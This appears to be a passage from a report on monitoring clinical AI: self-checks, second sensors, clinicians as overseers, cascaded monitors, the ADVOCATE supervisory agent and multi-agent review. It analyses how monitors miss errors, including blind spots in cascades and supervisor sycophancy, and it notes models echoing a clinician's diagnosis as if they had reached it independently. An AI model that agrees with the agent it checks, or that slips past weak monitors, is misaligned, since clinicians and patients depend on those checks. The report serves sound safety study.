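The researchers then estimated the effect for different proportions of scans with a bleed, because 45% of the test scans showed one, compared with about 17% in the hospital's recent practice. For scans where the product reported a bleed, the benefit grew as bleeds became rarer. When 5% of scans showed a bleed, reviewing the flagged cases improved accuracy by 38% relative to the product alone, with unnecessary reviews in 0.14% of cases. For scans where the product reported no bleed, the benefit nearly disappeared. At the same 5% rate, accuracy improved by 0.41% and unnecessary reviews rose to 1.4%, because almost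 all of those answers were already correct.

These gains assume that radiologists correct every error among the flagged scans. In practice they would miss some, particularly because the errors tend to involve small bleeds or features that look like bleeding. The actual gains would therefore likely be smaller.

The most worrying result is the 138 errors on which all six models agreed. For the counts to match the 1,315 bleeds in the dataset, 117 of these errors must have been bleeds that the product and all five networks missed, or about 9% of all bleeds. When all six models agreed, they were wrong in about 1 in 12 scans, and Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

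The five networks differ from the product in model and supplier, but they read the same scan, which helps to explain these shared misses. A barely visible bleed is hard for both the networks and the product to detect. The supplier hasn't disclosed whether it trained the product on the same public scans as the networks, so they may also share training data. Adding networks probably wouldn't solve this. One of the two measures of error detection levelled off at four or five networks, and the benefit of more training data began to level off at around 10,000 scans. Stanford HAI adds that a panel addresses only uncertainty in the prediction, and that poor image quality or faulty input data can also undermine an AI product.

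### How far AI evaluators agree

Two reliable AI evaluators reviewing the same work should usually reach the same verdict. Agreement in published studies ranges from almost none beyond chance to fairly strong, but the studies don't all measure the same thing.

Dinc and Ardic cite a 2026 study by Byun and colleagues in which three language models judged clinical reasoning about 1,000 hospital stays. The judges had to decide whether each conclusion followed from the evidence. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.087 and 0.223. Kappa allows for agreement by chance:

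κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa can be low even when judges agree often, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. Suppose two judges each approve 90% of conclusions. They would agree on 82% by chance, so if they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17. These judges rarely disagree, but they give little help in identifying the bad conclusions because they mostly object to different ones.

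At the other end of the range, Dinc and Ardic cite a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues in which AI judges scored summaries of patient records. The highest intraclass correlation was 0.818. This is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the summaries rather than between the evaluators, and 1 is again perfect. However, it compares AI scores with a reference assessment, while the kappa values compare AI judges with one another. The two studies also differ in task and scale, so the gap between 0.2 and 0.8 doesn't measure how much better one set of judges was.

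Scoring a summary against defined criteria seems more repeatable than deciding whether a chain of clinical reasoning is sound. So a hospital would do better to ask a reviewing model specific questions, such as whether every drug in a letter appears in the chart, than to ask it whether the letter is safe.

Models sometimes disagree because they use a scale differently. In *No-Harm-Jury*, five language models scored 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as wrong information and loss of privacy. One model's scores for social harm averaged about twice the jury's mean, while another's scores for wrong information averaged 40% of the jury's mean. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa took the median of the five scores for each kind of harm, so that one unusually strict or lenient model couldn't determine the result, and classed an answer as critical if any median reached 0.4.

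With a single reviewing model, the number of alarms at a threshold of 0.4 would depend on which model was used. If the supplier replaced that model, the number of alarms could double or halve without any change in the agent, and the hospital would need to reset the threshold. A jury reduces this problem but needs 35 model calls for each answer. This jury was also only partly independent, because one of its five jurors had written the answers.

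### A second measurement of the patient

Rules and reviewing models usually work from the record, and a panel of image models works from the same scan as the product. A second measurement adds new evidence. For the insulin pump, it could come from a glucose sensor of a different type, a blood sample run on a separate analyser, or a scale that weighs the syringe to show how much insulin has left it.

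Some insulin pumps stop the infusion when a glucose sensor reads too low. This protects against a bad dosing decision, but not against a bad reading if the dosing software uses the same sensor, as in the case of the sensor that read 3 mmol/L too high. The trial in surgical inpatients compared automated insulin delivery with a conventional pump, so we can't tell from its results how much a separate sensor would add.

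Comparing two sensors also requires a limit on how far their readings may differ. Suppose, in an invented example, that each sensor has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 mmol/L. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85 mmol/L. A limit of three standard deviations, about 2.5 mmol/L, would cause false alarms in 0.27% of comparisons. If the sensors are compared every five minutes, that is about four false alarms every five days.

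If one sensor then began reading 3 mmol/L too high, a single comparison would catch the fault about 70% of the time, and at least one of three would catch it about 97% of the time. A single comparison would catch an error of 1.5 mmol/L only 11% of the time. Averaging the differences over an hour would reveal it almost every time and cause fewer false alarms, but the pump could give wrong doses during that hour. In real sensors, errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so averaging helps less than in this example. Readings from a sensor under the skin also lag behind blood sugar when it changes quickly.

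If two sensors disagree, something is wrong, but the readings alone may not show which sensor is at fault. If one reads 8 and the other 3, the pump could act on the lower reading and pause the insulin until a nurse tests a blood sample, because very low blood sugar can do harm within minutes. The pause needs a time limit, since the patient may be at 8 and need the insulin. A third sensor would allow the pump to use the middle reading, provided the same drug or fault doesn't distort two of the sensors' readings.

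A second measurement can also catch omissions, because it doesn't depend on the pump issuing a command. If the pump holds its rate while blood sugar climbs, a separate sensor with its own alarm limit will register the rise. Weighing the syringe can reveal that a pump reported a dose it never delivered, which no check of its commands could detect.

A second sensor doesn't help the septic patient, however, if its alarm limits come from the pump's own target.

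## The clinician as the independent monitor

Unlike a second sensor, a doctor or nurse can question the pump's target. Many AI systems in healthcare depend on a person to do this kind of checking. *First, do NOHARM* notes that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it.

The argument for relying on clinicians has four premises:

1. The clinician has information that the AI system lacks.
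2. The clinician notices the error.
3. The clinician has time to check before the error does harm.
4. The clinician can stop or correct the action.

The clinician stops an error only if all four premises hold for it. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise holds for 80% of the errors that satisfy the ones before it. The clinician then stops 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the errors, and so misses more than half despite doing fairly well at every step.

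### What the clinician knows

A nurse at the bedside often has evidence that the pump lacks, such as news of an uncharted steroid. Clinicians who review drafted notes of their own consultations can also compare the draft with what they remember. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. According to the review, omissions may still be particularly hard to find.

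A clinician who wasn't present at the consultation has less to compare the AI's output with. Google's AMIE, a conversational AI system that takes medical histories, has a version designed for this situation. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), this "guardrailed" AMIE interviews an actor playing a patient, without giving individual medical advice. A primary care physician later reviews the case on a purpose-built screen and decides what to authorise.

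AMIE, an AI system, interviews the patient, and a physician must approve any advice before the patient receives it. This puts the check at the action boundary. The physician doesn't have to be available during the interview, but relies on the history that AMIE collected. If AMIE never asked about allergies, the physician has to notice the missing question and contact the patient. The evaluation centred on the quality of the consultations after the physician's approval. A good result could therefore come from a good AI system, a good reviewer or both, and a hospital couldn't learn from it how many of AMIE's errors the physicians caught.

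The clinician's judgement can also influence the model's output. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the concern that a model may repeat a clinician's diagnosis as though it came from independent analysis. A doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis may then mistake the model's agreement for a second opinion.

### Noticing wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers measure it by looking at what clinicians do when the AI's advice is wrong.

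*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions attributed to AI made even very experienced radiologists much less accurate at reading mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers made up the suggestions, so these rates may not apply to a real product.

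Clinicians would get some of these cases wrong without any advice, so a fair test needs a comparison group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, had one. The AI displayed a wrong diagnosis in 51 consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57%). In the comparison group, the AI ran without showing physicians its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 consultations, and physicians made the same error in 19 (40%).

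Much of the apparent deference therefore probably arose because the same patients misled both the physician and the software. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). Whether physicians deferred to the software or were misled by the same patients, the wrong diagnosis goes uncorrected, which is a problem for monitoring.

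In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They answered each question alone first, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. With the AI's help, their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

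For monitoring, the cases that matter are the ones where the AI was wrong. The published counts imply 92 of these among the 736 decisions:

| Physician's own answer | Decisions where the AI was wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 92 | 31 |

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' own answers were also wrong nearly half of the time, compared with 27% when the AI was right. Their errors therefore overlapped with the AI's more than chance would predict, as the errors of separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Physicians who had the right answer when the AI was wrong kept it about 65% of the time, so only about a third of the AI's errors ended in a correct decision.

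When physicians judged that at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases. When they judged that none did, they kept it in 23 of 25. Citations that seemed to support the AI's answer were therefore associated with a much weaker check on it, although citations are meant to help people check. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for the AI's.

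Pathologists did much better in a crossover trial of AI for reading lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. That count includes only cases where accuracy got worse with AI, so it leaves out errors the pathologist would have made anyway. Still, it suggests that automation bias can be modest when specialists can check the evidence themselves.

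Explaining the AI's reasoning may not stop clinicians from being misled by its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Clinicians may not learn to recognize a faulty AI system's errors through experience with it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as having high or low sensitivity to a drug. The outcomes showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this. A nurse using a pump that repeatedly labels a patient "insulin-sensitive" might have the same difficulty, even when blood sugar results contradict the label.

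### The NOHARM physician study

Most of these studies concern wrong answers, but a clinician reviewing a treatment plan also has to find what is missing. *First, do NOHARM*, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, suggests that finding omissions is the larger task. Its 100 core cases cover 10 areas of medicine and come from written questions that physicians sent to specialists at Stanford. At least three physicians rated each plausible action for benefit and harm.

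Following an AI system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Since more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, a clinician who checks only what the system recommended would miss most of them.

The researchers also ran a randomised crossover study of 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote management plans for six cases. They did two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked, including AI. The main score was

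F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Here precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts judged appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. More serious actions count for more. A plan scores 0.64 if 90% of its recommendations are appropriate but it includes only half of the appropriate actions.

Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. They used the assistant lightly, averaging 1.8 exchanges in the cases where they used it, and often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and the assistant, so the physicians' plans must have contained useful actions that the AI had missed.

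These results show that physicians can make poor use of good advice. The physicians relied on the AI too little, which is almost the opposite of automation bias. Some of the shortfall may also come from the scoring. The AI grader often counted an implied action as an omission, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may not have seen as part of the task.

The study is only indirect evidence about physicians as monitors. The physicians in it wrote their own plans with help, whereas a monitor judges an action that the AI is about to take. Leaving out a good suggestion is also a different failure from approving a dangerous one, and a physician who forgets to arrange a follow-up visit might still reliably stop a fatal dose. In addition, the cases were mostly low-urgency outpatient questions, which differ greatly from managing an insulin pump in intensive care.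 A direct test would give physicians finished AI plans, some with a harmful action or a serious gap, and count how many of the flawed plans they caught and how many sound ones they rejected.

Other research on people working with AI has found a similar pattern. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but the trial did not show that physicians with AI were better than AI alone. When the AI performs better than the clinician, a clinician who overrides it may add errors as well as remove them.

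### Time and situational awareness

Hospitals hope to save time, among other things, by using AI, but checking its output takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing notes. That may be quicker than writing them from scratch, but a busy doctor will be tempted to skim.

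*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, argues that a nominal "human in the loop" is not enough if clinicians can't reliably detect errors, lack time to examine the AI's outputs, or receive too many of them. It recommends closer oversight for riskier tasks, so some administrative tasks might only need a later audit. *First, do NOHARM* also describes a shift towards clinicians auditing AI systems, because continuously reviewing every case doesn't scale and is mentally unsustainable.

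If the insulin pump sets a rate every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day, and an intensive care nurse can't approve them all. A nurse who checks once an hour sees one decision in 12. An unsafe rate that starts at a random moment will run for half an hour on average, and up to an hour, before the next check.

Automation can also make each check less effective by reducing the nurse's situational awareness, which is an understanding of what is happening to the patient, why, and what will probably happen next. Checking about 70 items by hand, as in the SAM project's reference case, is tedious, but it tells the nurse about the patient's other treatments. If the pump does the checking, the nurse has less reason to look at those treatments.

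*Assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments* warns that autonomous technology in intensive care could remove nurses from the bedside. The safety argument for the autonomous pump assumes an attentive nurse who knows the patient, but the pump takes away some of the tasks that kept the nurse informed, which may weaken the argument. The size of this effect is unknown because hospitals don't yet use such a pump.

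The SAM project distinguishes between clinicians who check the pump routinely and clinicians who respond to its alarms. A nurse who waits for the alarm can judge independently what to do, but depends on the pump to know when to look. If the pump doesn't detect a problem, the nurse has no chance to correct it.

The septic patient needs the routine check because no alarm will prompt anyone to question the target. A hospital could schedule the check, for example by having a nurse examine the patient and review the drugs, the feed and the target every four hours. The schedule would limit how long a wrong target could go unnoticed and help the nurse stay familiar with the patient, but it would use up some of the time the pump saved.

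### The power to stop an action

A clinician who notices an error also needs a way to stop it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy that make it easier to judge whether the clinician has one. They assign a level to each task and action, because one product may have different powers for different tasks.

| Level | What the AI does | Clinician's role in each case |
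|---|---|---|
| A0 | Provides information | Decides and acts |
| A1 | Gives advice | Decides and acts |
| A2 | Prepares an action that is ready to carry out | Must authorise it before release |
| A3 | Acts within set bounds | Doesn't authorise each action at the time |
| A4 | Manages care and adapts over time | Doesn't authorise each action at the time |

The important boundary for a human monitor is between A2 and A3. At A2, the clinician must authorise an order, and so can stop a wrong one before it reaches the patient. Liu and Liu require this authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so approving 40 letters with one click doesn't count. At A3, the clinician can usually act only after the AI has acted. An insulin pump that changes its own rate within preset limits seems to belong at A3, at least for small changes. Its designers could still put large changes at A2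 by requiring a nurse's approval to, for example, double the rate.

The scale is a proposal and doesn't establish that any level is safe. Liu and Liu also stress that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

Clinicians in at least some intensive care units do have the power to intervene. The University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?* describes how Tom Lawton, a consultant in Bradford, every few weeks tries out an automated system for weaning patients off ventilators. Lawton has never let it run for more than four hours. Sooner or later it does something that makes no sense to Lawton and can't explain why, so Lawton turns it off.

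A clinician who stops an AI system because its decisions are puzzling is acting as an independent monitor, with the expertise and authority to intervene. But stopping the system doesn't reveal how often it was wrong. Some of the puzzling decisions may have been sound, in which case the patient lost a benefit. A clinician who can't find out the reason for a decision has to choose between trusting the system and stopping it, and either choice may be a mistake.

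### Watching every conversation

A clinician can also watch the AI continuously. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient had a text chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment, while a physician followed the conversation over a shared screen.

The physicians were trained and could interrupt the chat for four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by the chat, potential clinical harm, or the patient's request to stop. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The patient's own care provider received the transcript before the appointment, which added another check.

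No physician had to stop any of the 100 conversations. This is encouraging, but with a sample this small, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. With no stops to examine, the study also can't show how reliably the physicians would have recognised a dangerous conversation.

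Having a physician watch each chat makes sense in a first trial but would be hard to justify in routine care, because the physician could take the history instead. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* (Alemi, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper version for a chatbot that interviews people with depression and recommends antidepressants. A trained volunteer would receive every exchange in real time, with identifying details removed. The volunteer could stop the interview, tell the AI to correct itself, urge the patient to contact a crisis line or, if the patient had agreed in advance, call for help. If no volunteer were available, the system would close.

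The volunteers would mostly be people the patients suggest, or clinicians in training who need experience with patients. The chatbot would also look for 14 risk factors for suicide, so this is a combined design. In a test on 66 dialogues and case descriptions from textbooks, the AI agreed with a human rater on 97% of the risk factors. Alemi and colleagues caution that real conversations are more ambiguous.

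The observers in this plan would not be fully independent, because the AI system would train them and tell them what to watch for. If its instructions left out a warning sign, the AI and the observer might both miss it. Training from a separate source would reduce this risk. Closing the system when no observer is available prevents unwatched conversations, but a patient in distress at night might find no help. The closed page would therefore need to direct people to a crisis line. When Alemi and colleagues published the design, they had not yet built the observer component, so they had no data on how many dangerous exchanges a volunteer would catch.

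### Oversight after deployment

Close observation during a trial may not continue once a system enters ordinary use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinician oversight after deployment.

The finding doesn't fully support Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live, because a study may not mention informal checks, such as a nurse looking at the system every morning. Such checks can still catch errors, but they can easily lapse when the nurse changes jobs or the ward gets busy, and they leave no record of how many errors the nurse caught or missed. A hospital that relies on clinicians as its independent monitor needs to specify who checks the AI, how often,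 what evidence they use besides the AI's own display, and what they have the authority to stop.

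## Designs that combine self-monitoring with independent monitoring

A hospital that uses both self-monitoring and independent monitoring needs a rule for when the two disagree. For example, a pump's own forecast may look normal while a separate sensor raises an alarm, or an agent may report low confidence in a letter that a reviewing model approves. The rule affects how many errors get through and how many false alarms staff receive.

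### Three ways to combine two checks

The simplest rules are to act if either check raises an alarm, or to act only if both do. A third arrangement, a cascade, uses a check that needs few resources to decide which cases get one that needs more.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe (the figures are invented). Its self-check catches 60% of the unsafe actions and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. An independent monitor catches 70% and wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are independent, the results on average are:

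| Arrangement | Unsafe actions caught | False alarms | Precision | Actions the monitor examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check alone | 60 | 198 | 23% | 0 |
| Monitor alone | 70 | 495 | 12% | 10,000 |
| Either alarm | 88 | 683 | 11% | 10,000 |
| Both alarms | 42 | 10 | 81% | 10,000 |
| Cascade, self-check first | 42 | 10 | 81% | 258 |

The either-alarm rule misses only the unsafe actions that both checks miss, which is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 out of 100. But a false alarm from either check counts, so the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%, which gives about 683 false alarms among 9,900 safe actions. The both-alarm rule catches only 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the unsafe actions, and its false-alarm rate is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%.

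Switching from the both-alarm rule to the either-alarm rule catches 46 more unsafe actions and causes about 673 more false alarms, or roughly 15 for each extra unsafe action caught. That may be worthwhile if an alarm only prompts a nurse to check the patient, but not if it stops the insulin. A hospital can also use both rules at once, so that one alarm sends a message and two together block the action.

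The either-alarm and both-alarm rules are easy to confuse when checks give approval instead of raising alarms. Requiring both checks to approve an action is the either-alarm rule, because one objection is enough to stop the action.

The results change if the checks share failures. In the earlier example of 100 unsafe actions, a wrong record hid 20 of them from both checks. If each check's sensitivity stays the same, the either-alarm rule then catches 77 or 78 unsafe actions instead of 88, and the both-alarm rule catches 52 or 53 instead of 42. The both-alarm rule catches more only because the two checks now flag more of the same actions. In the extreme case, where the monitor flags everything the self-check flags, the both-alarm rule gives the same results as the self-check alone.

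### What a cascade misses

In the example, the cascade gives the same results as the both-alarm rule, because an alarm still needs both checks to agree, but the monitor examines only 258 actions instead of all 10,000. If the monitor is a pharmacist who spends three minutes on each action, this takes about 13 hours instead of 500.

However, the 40 unsafe actions that the self-check misses never reach the pharmacist, so even a pharmacist who never made a mistake could catch only the other 60.

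Making the first check more sensitive helps catch more unsafe actions, but it also gives the monitor more cases to review. If the designers lower the check's alarm threshold so that it flags 90% of unsafe actions and 20% of safe ones, it sends 2,070 cases to the monitor, about eight times as many as before. The original monitor catches 63 of the 90 unsafe actions in that group, with 99 false alarms. A perfect reviewer would catch all 90.

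Many designs use the agent's own confidence as the first check. For example, *READY or Not* (2026) describes an agent that answers audit questions about patients' records and states its confidence in each answer. The system accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Because this step comes after the agent has finished, researchers can test other thresholds on recorded cases without running the agent again. But at any useful threshold, a wrong answer stated with high confidence goes through without review.

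One remedy is to send some cases to the second check whatever the first one finds. For example, every order for insulin or a blood thinner could go to the pharmacist, because mistakes with these drugs are dangerous. The hospital could also review a random sample of unflagged actions, mostly to measure how many errors the first check misses. In the original example, reviewing 5% of the 9,742 unflagged actions would add 487 cases and catch only about two of the 40 missed errors, but after several months of sampling the hospital could roughly estimate the total missed.

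A cascade in which the nurse reviews the pump's target only after an alarm would miss the septic patient, because the pump raises no alarm.

### The ADVOCATE programme

The US government is funding a combined design for patients with heart failure. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched the ADVOCATE programme in January 2026 and in September announced the teams that are to build it. The design includes AI agents that care for patients between appointments and a supervisory agent that monitors those agents.

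Patients with heart failure often need several drugs, and someone has to raise the doses gradually over months while checking blood pressure and kidney function. *ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) reports that only about 1% of eligible patients in large registries were on target doses of at least three of the four main drug classes. Leaving treatment unchanged is therefore harmful, but a wrong change can also harm patients by raising potassium to a dangerous level or injuring the kidneys.

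Three companies are developing patient-facing agents that can act alone in some situations and escalate to clinicians in others. ARPA-H describes their designs:

- **Updoc** separates the conversation from clinical authority. A rules system built by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent can carry it out.
- **Atman Health** combines a language model that talks to patients with a separate engine for clinical decisions.
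- **Tempus AI** is extending an existing patient app, which will analyse a patient's condition more deeply when it detects a meaningful change.

Updoc's rules act as a monitor at the action boundary, although the same supplier provides both the rules and the agent. Atman's engine, which Hodson reports has more than 9,000 clinical criteria, makes decisions instead of checking those made elsewhere. This makes its reasoning easier to inspect and repeat. But if the language model misunderstands a patient's description of a symptom, the engine may apply a correct rule to the wrong information, so the system still needs a monitor for that kind of error.

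Stanford University is building the supervisory agent. Its design has three stages that use progressively more computation: an outlier filter, a rule-based screen, and an AI agent that audits a case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. The design is a cascade if only cases flagged by an earlier stage reach the audit. In that case, the audit could miss a monitored agent's failure to change a drug dose, because the omission might look normal to the filter. To catch such omissions, the rules would need to cover actions that should have happened as well as those that did.

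Under ARPA-H's January call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the supervisor should assess the risk of both action and inaction, let an output proceed or send it to a clinician, and move the patient-facing agent into a safe mode if the agent's reasoning deteriorates.

ARPA-H considers it essential that developers build and train the supervisor's model independently of the patient-facing agent, partly to minimise "AI sycophancy", in which a supervisor tends to agree with the agent it checks. A team could bid for both parts, but only with technically independent proposals, according to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Stanford supplies the supervisor and is not among the developers of the patient-facing agents, so the two parts have different suppliers as well as separate training.

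The two kinds of agent are less independent in other ways. The same health systems supply patient records for developing both, and their clinicians give feedback on both. The supervisor also reads the same patient messages as the agent it monitors. Two separately developed agents could even start from the same commercial foundation model (the large general-purpose model underneath an agent), since teams may not build their own.

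The call sets a target of more than 95% for the supervisor's ability to judge the patient-facing agent's accuracy by the end of the second year. If this means the share of outputs it judges correctly, a supervisor could easily meet the target without catching any errors. For example, if 3% of outputs were wrong, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time. A supervisor with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would be much more useful, but out of 10,000 outputs it would catch 285 of the 300 wrong ones and raise 485 false alarms. The call also sets targets for judging risk and uncertainty, which a supervisor that approved everything might fail. The evaluators will still need to report sensitivity and false alarms separately.

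The programme has no results yet. In early December 2026, ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page listed the aims and the teams but no findings. The schedule in the January call runs for 39 months:

| Time from the start | Planned step |
|---|---|
| Month 9 | An outside evaluator begins tests on synthetic patients |
| Month 21 | Tests begin with people, comparing the agents with cardiologists |
| Month 24 | The patient-facing agents are ready for deployment |
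| Months 25 to 39 | Health systems run randomised studies |

The developers also have to submit the patient-facing system to the US Food and Drug Administration within 24 months of the contract award, or by around September 2028. The outside evaluator is the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente lead the work in health systems. Manesh Patel, the technical lead of Duke's project, says in Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* that AI in medicine has "great promise but little proof".

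The randomised studies may not supply that proof for the supervisor, because the plan is to compare patients who use the patient-facing agent with patients who receive usual care. A good result would support the whole system, but it couldn't show how much of the benefit came from the supervisor. Measuring that would require giving some patients the same agent with a different form of monitoring, such as routine approval by a clinician.

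### AI agents that check one another

Researchers have tested smaller teams of AI agents on written cases. These experiments mostly measure whether a team gives a better answer than a single model, so they are only indirect evidence of how well one system catches another's errors.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges agents in three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. For each question, one component chooses the medical roles and another assigns them to tiers. Every agent then gives a risk level, a confidence score and its reasoning, and recommends whether to escalate. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, or the tier agrees on it, the case can go to the next tier, which may accept it or send it back. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

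The system came first on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, its clearest gain was on medical triage, where it scored 62.0%, compared with 57.1% for the next-best methods. On multiple-choice safety questions it scored 92.0% against 91.3%, a difference smaller than the reported variation of about two points.

The researchers then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Removing the first tier reduced safety most and removing the third reduced it least. This fits a cascade design, in which later tiers can't correct errors that never reach them. However, the first tier had three agents and the third had one, so removing the first tier also removed more agents. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the paper describes lower scores on the benchmark as safer but treats higher scores as better.

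A test that varied the order of the models provides more persuasive evidence. Putting the strongest model in the first tier and weaker ones above it worked almost as well as using the strongest model in every tier. Putting the weakest first was worse. If a hospital with a limited budget saves its best model for difficult cases, a weaker model doing the first check may not recognise which cases are difficult.

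The system's agents often requested human review when their confidence was above 90%, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk, so low confidence was not the main reason for the requests. Escalating cases based on risk as well as uncertainty can therefore bring in a person even when the agents are confident. In an additional study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

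*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which three councils of four models each answered 100 written eye cases. The models in a council answered separately, then ranked all four answers without knowing which model had written each one. One of the four, acting as chair, read the answers and reviews and wrote the council's response.

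| Council | Harmful answers, members' average | Harmful answers, council | Correct diagnosis, members' average | Correct diagnosis, council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 22.5% | 10.0% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Fast models | 31.8% | 16.0% | 86.5% | 96.0% |
| Open-source models | 38.5% | 22.0% | 83.2% | 91.0% |

The comparison with the members' average favors the councils, because a hospital could use the best member instead. Combining a strong model with weaker ones can produce worse answers than using the strong model by itself. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers in about 9% of cases, compared with 16% for the fast council it belonged to.

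Omissions accounted for 60.4% of the councils' harmful answers and 44.5% of the individual models'. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a council may discard a relevant finding if its members don't agree on it. The published counts could also mean that councils reduced omissions but reduced other kinds of harm more, since harm from omission alone occurred in about 10% of the councils' answers and 14% of the individual models'. Two AI judges graded the answers and agreed only moderately on which were harmful.

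### Extra computation or independence?

A team of models can outperform a single model because its members make different errors or because it produces more responses. Each eye case took nine model responses: four answers, four reviews and the chair's final response. Misaghi and colleagues did not test whether one model given nine attempts would also have improved, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

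If the gain comes from extra computation, a hospital could get it by running the same model again, without buying from a second supplier, but if it comes from independence, the hospital needs a different model.

The main tests of Tiered Agentic Oversight seem to have used the same model in every role, so those gains could come from different roles, discussion or additional calls, but not from differences between models. In one comparison, a single model that played all the roles came close to the full system. But additional calls alone were not enough. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, majority voting scored 85.2% on the multiple-choice safety questions, while a single answer scored 90.8%.

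A fair test compares a team of different models with a team of the same size made up of copies of one model. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with three "doctor" agents that discussed a case under a supervisor. The table gives the share of rare-disease cases in which the first diagnosis was correct.

| Model | One model alone | Three copies |
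|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 31.8% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 33.3% |

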